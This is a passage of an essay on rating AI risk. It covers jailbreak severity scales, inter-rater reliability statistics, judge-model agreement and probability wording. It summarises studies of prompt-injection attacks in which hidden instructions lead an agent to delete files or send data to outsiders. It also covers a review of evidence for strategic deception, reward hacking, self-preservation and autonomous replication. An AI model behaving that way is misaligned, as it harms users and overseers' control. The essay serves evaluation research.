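Most of the users in that survey still considered the system useful. Wixey explains in *Prioritizing patching* that the system serves a need, because companies have to know which flaws are worst in order to fix those first. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a thread on the Dailydave security mailing list, one participant argues that the score is only one element of an organisation's risk and that people who rely on it alone are managing their flaws badly. The participant is right about severity and risk, but doesn't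 answer the objection to the formula. The argument also underestimates how readily people misuse a single number, such as the one the card industry's rule relied on.

### From ratings to an action

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a decision tree instead of a score. An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw, each with a few possible answers. The questions include whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and how badly people or the organisation's mission could suffer. Together, the answers determine an action. For an organisation that installs fixes, the actions range from deferring the fix to applying it immediately. A software maker uses a different tree to decide how urgently to write the fix.

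The method replaces arithmetic with direct judgment. Four questions with three answers each produce 81 combinations, few enough for a committee to choose an action for each and check that a worse answer never leads to a slower response. Doing this by hand for 2,592 combinations would be impractical, which is part of the appeal of a formula. The tree also contains value judgments, but a hospital that disagrees with one can change that branch without recalculating the rest.

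Trees have their own weaknesses. If 300 flaws end up under "immediate", the tree doesn't show which to fix first. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees*, from the security centre where Spring's group worked, describes a pilot that gave all participants the same information about each flaw. The pilot could therefore test whether the questions were clear, but not whether two organisations that research a flaw separately would choose the same action. In earlier informal tests, people had often disagreed because they understood the situation differently.

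An AI developer could build a similar decision tree by asking, for example, whether a model can complete an attack unaided, whether outsiders can download it and whether the planned safeguards have passed testing. Each path would end in an action such as release, restricted access or delay. A developer makes only a few such decisions a year, so it has little use for a number for sorting thousands of cases.

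### Grading the severity of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards. Developers receive many reports of jailbreaks, so they have a stronger reason to want a score. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's dimensions as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Whether the system repeats the faults of CVSS depends largely on how it combines these dimensions.

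In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft covering cyberattacks that has four very similar axes and an explicit rule for combining them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as also modelled on CVSS.

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? |
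| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? |

The scorer adds the four ratings, and the total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or because the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

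Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the axes would fit that aim if one step on any axis multiplied the harm by roughly the same factor, as in the tenfold example above. Anthropic gives no evidence that the steps are equal in this way. If each axis has a step numbered 1, a jailbreak rated 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one rated 1 on all four axes. The first gives expert-level help through a narrow, laborious and secret method, while the second gives slight help through a somewhat broader and easier one. The right to raise a level can correct an underestimate, but it makes the final level depend partly on judgment outside the formula.

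Stopping at zero gain improves on a plain sum. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing scheme, takes a weighted sum of four proportions: the shares of AI vendors, models and subjects affected, and the fidelity of the output. Its worked example scores 6.95 out of 10, and would still score 4.55 if fidelity fell from 80% to zero. Adding proportions is easier to defend than adding ordered levels, but the weights still have to be chosen.

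Anthropic's draft also addresses part of the criticism by Spring and colleagues. Its final result is a whole-number level, and it takes into account what attackers can already do. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would be level 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A level therefore needs a date, since it can fall without any change in the model.

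A shared scale may also help when developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outside researchers report, a problem Gleave describes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. With four separate ratings, the two sides can at least see whether they disagree about breadth or about capability gain. They could not see this if the developer published only the level.

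### Keeping the order without inventing distances

The simplest remedy is to publish the separate ratings without a composite. If one jailbreak is rated at least as high as another on every axis and higher on at least one, readers can rank them without arithmetic. If each is rated higher on a different axis, whoever ranks them has to say which axis matters more and why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes this approach to definitions of artificial general intelligence, using a matrix that rates each family of definitions on five ordinal criteria. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and acknowledges that others still need to test it.

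An evaluator who has hundreds of ratings and needs one estimate can fit a statistical model designed for ordered data. Katoch and colleagues recommend the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of item response theory. In this model, the odds of receiving level $k$ instead of level $k-1$ are

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = e^{\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k},$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the trait in the AI model under test, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task and $\alpha$ is the severity of the judge. Each step has its own height, $\tau_k$, which the evaluator estimates from the data. Suppose that $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ is 1, that $\tau_4$ is 1 and that $\tau_5$ is 3. A rating of 4 is then as likely as a 3, but a 5 is only about a seventh as likely as a 4. The model doesn't assume that the two steps are equal, as a plain average does.

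Katoch and colleagues combined this approach with a model of head-to-head comparisons and applied it to MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The resulting ranking ordered about one pair of chatbots in ten differently from a simpler ranking that ignored the judges' biases. Most of the corrections were for biases such as a preference for longer answers, so the result doesn't show how much harm averaging ordered scores does. The model also assumes that a single trait explains all the ratings, which may not be true for something as varied as deception.

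Even in a well-fitted model, the units of $\theta$ reflect how readily judges award high ratings, not how much damage a system could do. A one-unit increase in $\theta$ multiplies the odds of each step up in rating by about 2.7, but the expected number of victims might rise by a much larger or smaller factor. Finding that factor requires estimating the harm itself.

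## Do raters agree more on a coarser scale?

The same transcript may get a level 4 from a strict reviewer and a level 3 from a lenient one. A popular remedy is to offer fewer levels. This raises the share of identical ratings, because two people have fewer ways to disagree on a yes-or-no question, but it usually lowers reliability, which accounts for the agreement expected by chance.

### Agreement by chance

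In a hypothetical case, two reviewers read 100 transcripts and flag those in which a model behaved deceptively. Both flag the same 2, both clear the same 90, and each flags 4 that the other clears. Their percentage agreement, the share of transcripts they rated identically, is 92%.

That sounds excellent, but each reviewer flagged only 6 transcripts. Two people who flagged 6 at random without reading anything would both clear a given transcript 88.4% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both flag it 0.4% of the time, so they would agree on about 88.7%. Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

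$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here kappa is 0.0328 divided by 0.1128, or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa is low because when one reviewer flags a transcript, the other confirms it only 2 times in 6. If all 10 flagged transcripts were deceptive, either reviewer alone would have missed 4 of them.

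Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If the reviewers had both flagged 46 transcripts and both cleared 46, with the same 8 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) gives a real case of this kind. Two people checked a panel of three judge models, which had decided whether a chatbot's answers pointed out a danger in a picture. They agreed with the panel's majority on 93.8% and 95.7% of the answers, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.91, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. These figures exclude the answers for which a person chose "can't tell", 4 for one and 6 for the other. If those count as failures to agree, each person matched the panel on 90 answers out of 100.

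Dangerous behaviour is usually rare, so two raters can have high percentage agreement even if they seldom agree on which cases are dangerous. An evaluator can make this visible by publishing all four counts (both raters said dangerous, both said safe, only the first said dangerous, only the second did), which take up little more room than a kappa.

### Statistics for levels and numbers

On a five-level scale, unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the distance, so a gap of four levels counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Squaring the distance assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which they may not be even when they are in the right order.

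Krippendorff's alpha can avoid that assumption. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. A disagreement counts as 1 for yes-or-no ratings and as the squared difference for numerical ratings. For ordered levels, its size depends on how many of the ratings fall between the two levels. In the deception example, $D_o$ is 0.08. The 200 ratings include 12 flags, so two drawn at random differ 11.3% of the time. $D_e$ is therefore 0.113, and alpha is also about 0.29.

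The intraclass correlation is meant for numbers. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others. In this version, a constant one-point difference between two raters therefore counts as disagreement, even if they rank every item identically.

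*Measurement Without Validity* recommends choosing a statistic based on the type of score and the number of raters. Its advice mentions Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more raters.

| Type of score | The same two raters throughout | Three or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered classes | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered levels | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
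| Numbers | Intraclass correlation | Alpha for numbers |
| Any type, with ratings missing | Alpha | Alpha |

It also proposes minimum values for alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. These cut-offs are conventions, but many researchers would improve their papers by reporting alpha or a similar statistic at all. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance.

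The author and three AI raters agreed well on which papers those were, with an alpha of 0.834. They agreed less on whether each paper's statistic suited its design. The share of papers each rater faulted ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Both questions could be answered with a yes or no, but the second required more judgment.

### More identical ratings, less reliability

Suppose two reviewers' impressions of how severe each transcript is follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and each reviewer sorts the transcripts into levels of equal size. Adding levels raises one of the two measures of agreement and lowers the other.

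| Number of levels | Identical ratings | Weighted kappa (squared distances) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.79 |

With two levels, kappa is $(2/\pi)\arcsin(0.8)$, or 0.59. The reviewers agree on most transcripts, but a small difference of opinion about a transcript near the middle puts it in opposite classes. With five levels, the same difference usually moves their ratings only one step apart, and the ratings still show that both reviewers found some transcripts much worse than others. Most of the gain from adding levels comes by the fifth.

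An evaluator who used plain kappa for the five levels would get only 0.33 and might conclude that two levels were more reliable. Plain kappa counts a near miss as full disagreement, so it penalises finer scales, where near misses are more common.

Psychologists have studied the same question. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, simulated raters using scales with 2 to 100 points. Reliability rose steadily up to seven points and hardly at all after that. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven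 points. When people repeated their ratings later, the ratings tended to be less consistent on scales with more than ten points.

Preston and Colman measured how consistent people are with themselves, which is easier than getting different people to agree. Their participants also rated restaurants, a more familiar task than rating transcripts for deception. Still, the results fit the SafeAtlas-VL experiment, in which people could confirm about seven steps on a 100-point scale of harmful content. Five to seven levels seems a reasonable starting point for human raters, provided the levels are defined well enough for different people to use them the same way.

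### Experts with different standards

Experts can understand a scale's levels differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with written descriptions, covering qualities such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

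The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, all below 0.40, the usual cutoff for "poor" agreement. When all the scales were pooled, the figure was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. The material may explain some of this. If leading chatbots give responses of similar quality, raters have little variation to detect, just as kappa tends to be low when flags are rare.

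But the psychiatrists also had different standards. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

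A coarser scale would not have resolved this disagreement. If scores of 3 or more counted as adequate, rater A would have passed every response and rater C would have failed at least 92% of them. If scores of 2 or more counted as adequate, they would have agreed on at least 92% of responses, but only because both would have passed nearly everything. Kappa would be zero, because when one rater passes every response, the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement.

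The raters disagreed most about some of the gravest risks. The average deviation between raters was about 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those that might punish behaviour related to attention-deficit disorder. Messages describing severe symptoms also produced more disagreement (0.55) than those describing mild (0.51) or moderate ones (0.50). These differences are modest, and three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ, but the results are evidence against assuming that experts will naturally agree when the stakes are high.

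Averaging several raters' scores gives a steadier number. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of the average of $k$ similar raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The average of these three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may not match any clinician's actual judgment. This is a serious problem on the boundaries scale, where A's 4 and C's 2 average to a 3 that neither would give. Averaging is easier to defend when raters share a standard and differ because of inattention or uncertainty.

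### Judge models that agree

AI judges can agree far better than the psychiatrists did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a seven-level scale for attacks in which instructions hidden in a document or email hijack an AI agent. The levels describe actions. At level 3, the agent does something irreversible that affects only its own user, such as deleting a file. At level 4, the effect reaches someone else, and at level 5, the agent gives another party continuing access. Level 6 is an escalating chain of harmful actions.

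Three judge models from different companies rated 188 episodes from plain descriptions of what the agent had done. Their alpha was 0.91, and each gave the same level as a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of episodes. Agreement was probably high largely because the judges were asked about observable actions, such as whether an agent sent an email to a stranger, which is easier to judge than whether a reply was empathetic.

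The material was also easy to sort. According to the program, 94 episodes were at level 0 (no harm) and 79 at level 4, so these two levels accounted for 92% of the sample. The high alpha mostly shows that the judges could tell these two levels apart. It is weak evidence of agreement at the top of the scale, where there was one episode at level 5 and three at level 6.

All three judges put all three level-6 episodes at level 4. In these episodes, the agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the record. The judges noticed the sending but gave no extra weight to the deletion. Their shared instructions to score the "single worst outcome" may have contributed, because they discourage attention to chains of actions. The program's rating of level 6 is also debatable. Its own table puts deleting an email at level 3 and sending one to an outsider at level 4, so it isn't obvious that the deletion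 makes the episode more severe. The judges' agreement can't settle which rating is right, and an evaluator who had only their ratings would have seen no sign of a problem.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between agreement and validity in emotional support conversations. Its panel of five judge models had an alpha of 0.91, but on real support conversations the judges' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with human ratings, and 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. This doesn't prove the judges wrong, because the human ratings were bunched near the top of a five-point scale and people agree poorly about such conversations anyway. But the high alpha doesn't show that the judges are right either.

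Repeating a rating with the same judge model is even less informative. Huang and colleagues found a spread of 0.095 points on a ten-point scale between repeated ratings by one judge, compared with 1.439 points between different judges. The two spreads were almost unrelated, so judges could disagree about an item even when one of them rated it consistently. An evaluator who runs one judge ten times and reports a narrow error bar has measured only that judge's consistency, not the larger disagreement between judges.

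### Comparing two at a time

In pairwise comparison, raters see two transcripts and say which is worse instead of assigning each a level. A strict rater and a lenient one can therefore give the same answer even if they would never give the same score. From many such answers, the evaluator can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each transcript's position $\theta$ on a common scale. In this model, the chance that A ranks above B is $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used for capabilities.

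As Katoch and colleagues point out, a comparison can't show that both items are bad. Whether a model wins or loses every comparison with its rivals therefore doesn't establish whether it is too dangerous to release. To judge from comparisons whether a model has reached a threshold, the evaluator would have to include transcripts that specialists have already placed at that threshold, and ask whether the new ones are worse.

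Judge models also have biases when comparing answers. Using data from a chatbot test, Katoch and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would pick a model from its own company about 60% of the time when two answers were equally good. They gave no interval for that estimate. They also reported a preference for whichever answer came second, but the interval for that effect included zero.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses pairwise comparisons to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each model had to say which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, matching the researchers' preferences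 on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Since guessing would give 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.20 and 0.54.

The figure for human agreement is indirect. Baig and colleagues derived the preferences from the 1-to-5 scores, and for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. They therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

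These were also the clearer cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. In the full set of first impressions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was 68% for the 65 comparisons that researchers judged with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting aside difficult cases, which is reasonable when building a test, but someone who has to judge every proposal can't do it.

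Showing two proposals together hardly helped the best model, Fable 5, which still got 58% when it scored one proposal at a time and Baig and colleagues compared the scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to do.

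With 92 pairs, a result between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing, so Fable 5 was at the edge of that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with these researchers. That may be a failure of the models, but the researchers initially agreed only weakly with each other, so it's unclear how much there was to learn. A commenter on *TASTE*'s page on the LessWrong forum estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

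### Making ratings more consistent

The best-supported remedy is to define each level by something raters can observe or count. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges could count features of a conversation, the spread between strong judge models fell by 85%, and the models agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. A much weaker judge hardly improved, so judges still need to be competent even when the rubric is clear. Written descriptions can also leave plenty of room for opinion, as in *TASTE*, where 1 meant typical output from a language model and 5 meant work comparable to a full-time safety researcher's.

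A countable rule can also produce agreement by narrowing the question. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether each response included a statement that it came from an AI. But using that as the test of good boundaries would have imposed C's standard on A without showing that C was right. Someone has to choose the standard and defend it before the ratings begin.

Training raters takes less work than rewriting a scale, but the evidence for short sessions is weak. After 90 minutes of training, the psychiatrists still didn't reach an acceptable level of agreement on any scale, though the study had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the training. Discussion can catch simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. But two raters may also come to agree because one is more persuasive, so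 an evaluator should collect ratings before and after the discussion, and compare the final ones with ratings from people who took no part in it.

Evaluators can correct for strict and lenient raters with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity. The correction matters most when raters give only a yes or no. If one reviewer flags 30 of 100 transcripts and another flags 70, they must disagree on at least 40, even if they rank all 100 in the same order. To tell whether a rater is strict or was given a bad batch of transcripts, the evaluator needs raters to be linked, either by rating some of the same items or through other raters with whom they share items.

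Correcting for severity with a single figure would not have fixed the psychiatrists' ratings, because the differences between raters were not constant. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons but lower in 15%. Their averages differed by 1.69 points on the boundaries scale and by about 0.4 to 0.7 on most others. A correction also can't recover much information when a rater gives almost every item a 2.

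Some disagreement will remain after all of this, and an evaluator can then show how much it matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of them independently rated each study's validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. The team then used fixed rules to turn the ratings and the direction of the findings into a label for each property. "Weakly plausible", for instance, means that limited evidence supports the property, and is not an estimate of its probability. Finally, the team worked out which labels a stricter or more generous rater might have reached.

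| Property | Published label | Effect of a strict rater | Effect of a generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting autonomously towards goals) | Weakly plausible | Falls to speculative | Rises to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | No change | Rises to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation (the same for all four) | Weakly plausible | Falls to speculative | No change |
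| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Hardens to highly implausible | Reverses to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | No change | Rises to highly plausible |

Every label changes under at least one alternative. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, even the direction changes. Oddly, the strict rater's conclusion on situational awareness is firmer than the published one, probably because the strict rater excludes the weaker positive studies and leaves nothing to counter the strongest negative study. A reader who saw only "weakly implausible" would not know that this label changes so easily, or that the one for strategic deception is more stable.

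Uuk and colleagues imagined the strict and generous raters, so the table shows what the team thought a reasonable colleague might conclude. Outside specialists who rescored the same 19 studies might disagree by more than one label, or by less.

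## Do words such as "unlikely" and "low risk" convey a definite meaning?

Raters who choose the same word can still disagree about what it means. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

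In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls asking the other members of his board what they had meant by "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Some twenty specialists had worked on the draft that used the phrase, and a committee of the intelligence agencies had revised it, but none of them had noticed the disagreement. Reviewers check whether a draft's wording fits their own opinion, and "serious possibility" fitted all of their opinions.

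### Kent's five phrases

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases definite meanings. They first assigned separate odds to each of 11 expressions, but soon decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. In their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five levels.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 points |
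| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that writers must never strengthen or weaken it with another word. Kent explains that any horse in a race of ten could possibly win, even one with three legs. An analyst who has evidence about the odds should state them, but one who has none can at least use "possible" to alert the reader that some contingency planning may be needed. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it "could not rule out" critical cyber capabilities likewise gave no odds, but it was enough to justify preparing safeguards.

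The chart never became official. Some colleagues pinned it to their walls and others laughed at it. The number of accepted synonyms grew, partly because the directors of the CIA wrote their own phrases into drafts and no one could overrule them. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of analysts, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

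### The Iraq estimate and the official scales

Pressure for common rules grew after a much more serious failure. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties". A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence in each judgment and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels of confidence, so agencies used them inconsistently.

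Better vocabulary would have solved only part of the problem. Kent's essay opens with an aerial photograph of an airfield. The airfield's existence is a fact, but its military purpose is a judgment from circumstantial evidence, so the briefing officer says "almost certainly". The 2002 estimate presented some judgments as facts. A scale of words can help analysts mark the difference, but it can't help them detect an unreliable source.

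The current US scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British agencies use a "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a third scale.

| US directive | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
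| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
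| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The US bands meet but don't overlap, so a small change of opinion at 55% turns a "roughly even chance" into "likely". *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) explains that the top band stops at 99% because the agencies regard complete certainty as unattainable. The IPCC's bands do overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and the IPCC expects authors to choose the narrowest band that the evidence supports.

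The British bands have gaps of five points between them, which together cover 30 points of the scale. Because of these gaps, moving from "unlikely" to "highly unlikely" reflects a difference of at least five points. The gaps make most sense if analysts think in steps of five. Analysts who do so can find a word for every estimate except 50%, but someone who has calculated a 22% chance has to round it or give the number. Kent's chart also has gaps, between 12% and 20% and between 60% and 63%.

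A reader who knows one scale can easily misread a report that uses another. An event with a 3% chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although stronger terms also apply, while "unlikely" starts at 20% in the US directive. A "very unlikely" event has up to a 20% chance on the US scale and at most 10% on the IPCC's. If a report describes the chance that an AI system is secretly misaligned, this difference could affect whether anyone should run the system at all.

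### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

All three systems separate analytic confidence, the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, from likelihood. The US directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*, tells analysts not to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also tells them to explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and how the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change their level of uncertainty. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. IPCC authors base theirs on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees.

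An AI evaluator following the US rule might write: "The model is unlikely to be able to complete this attack. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has tested the model with specialist tools." A reader learns the evaluator's best guess and how easily another test might overturn it.

Everyday English blurs the distinction between confidence and likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that people say they are "highly confident" that a team will win when they mean that a win is very likely. The phrase can't have had this meaning in a US intelligence estimate that defined confidence separately, but readers may not notice the definition.

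Irwin and Mandel (2023) found in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* that professionals also confuse confidence with probability. Their two experiments had 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence should affect the width of an estimate, so someone told that the chance is 70% with low confidence should think of a wide range around 70%. But the confidence terms changed participants' best guesses more than the width of their ranges, among analysts and others alike. Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences is therefore probably not enough. An evaluator should also explain what low confidence implies, for instance that the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

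### Whether official definitions change how people read

*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested whether readers apply the IPCC's definitions of probability words, using more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and another saw the numerical range printed beside the word in each sentence.

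People who had the IPCC's table still read the words as closer to 50% than intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meanings and made them distinguish the four terms more sharply. The pattern was similar across countries and languages, so the problem isn't specific to English.

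In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a comparable experiment on the US scale with 924 people online. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click to open the table of definitions, or hold the cursor over a word to see its range. The last group saw the range in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Only the brackets helped substantially. On average, 66% of answers in that group matched the official scale, compared with 32% in the group given words alone. Kent's supporters had wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate, but this experiment suggests that would have achieved little, because readers don't reliably look things up. Even with the range in front of them, people gave a third of their answers outside it. Some may have understood the word but disagreed with the forecast, and answered with their own opinion.

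Neither experiment studied officials making real decisions. An official who reads intelligence reports every day may learn the scale better than a volunteer, although the planner who questioned Kent also read them every day.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, propose basing the definitions on how readers already use the words instead. Researchers first ask people what numbers they associate with each word, then set the official bands around the common answers. This should reduce misreading, since readers have less to unlearn, but it can't eliminate misreading because people differ, and bands that suit one language or profession may not suit another.

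*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. "Unlikely" may therefore convey a higher probability for a pandemic than for a failed product launch. A developer that uses the word for catastrophes might alarm readers more than it intends, but nobody can tell by how much unless it states the probability it means.

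### Why analysts prefer words, and the replies

Kent disparagingly called his opponents "poets". One of them replied that Kent's side was using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent had conceded part of this when he abandoned his 11 steps. But the objection applies much more to a single figure such as "73%" than to a range. "Between 55% and 80%" is no more precise than "likely" with its official definition, and readers can understand it without knowing that definition.

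The poets also argued that when analysts have no evidence for any odds, they would look silly writing "probably" but could suggest some likelihood with "may well" or "distinctly possible". Kent called this a way to "say something without saying it". Such phrases are misleading if the writer has no view about the odds, and a writer who does have a view could express it honestly as a wide range.

The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a carefully chosen phrase doesn't help a reader who wants only the general idea. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Later experiments provide a better answer than he had in 1964, since adding numbers in brackets doubled the share of answers that matched the scale.

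Phrases such as "serious possibility" also protect the analyst, who can claim to have been right whether or not the attack comes. But they make calibration impossible to check, and an agency that can't tell its good forecasters from its bad ones has little chance of improving. Numbers carry a risk for the analyst too, because an official might treat a 30% forecast as a promise that an attack won't happen and blame the analyst if it does. The only real protection against that is a track record over many forecasts.

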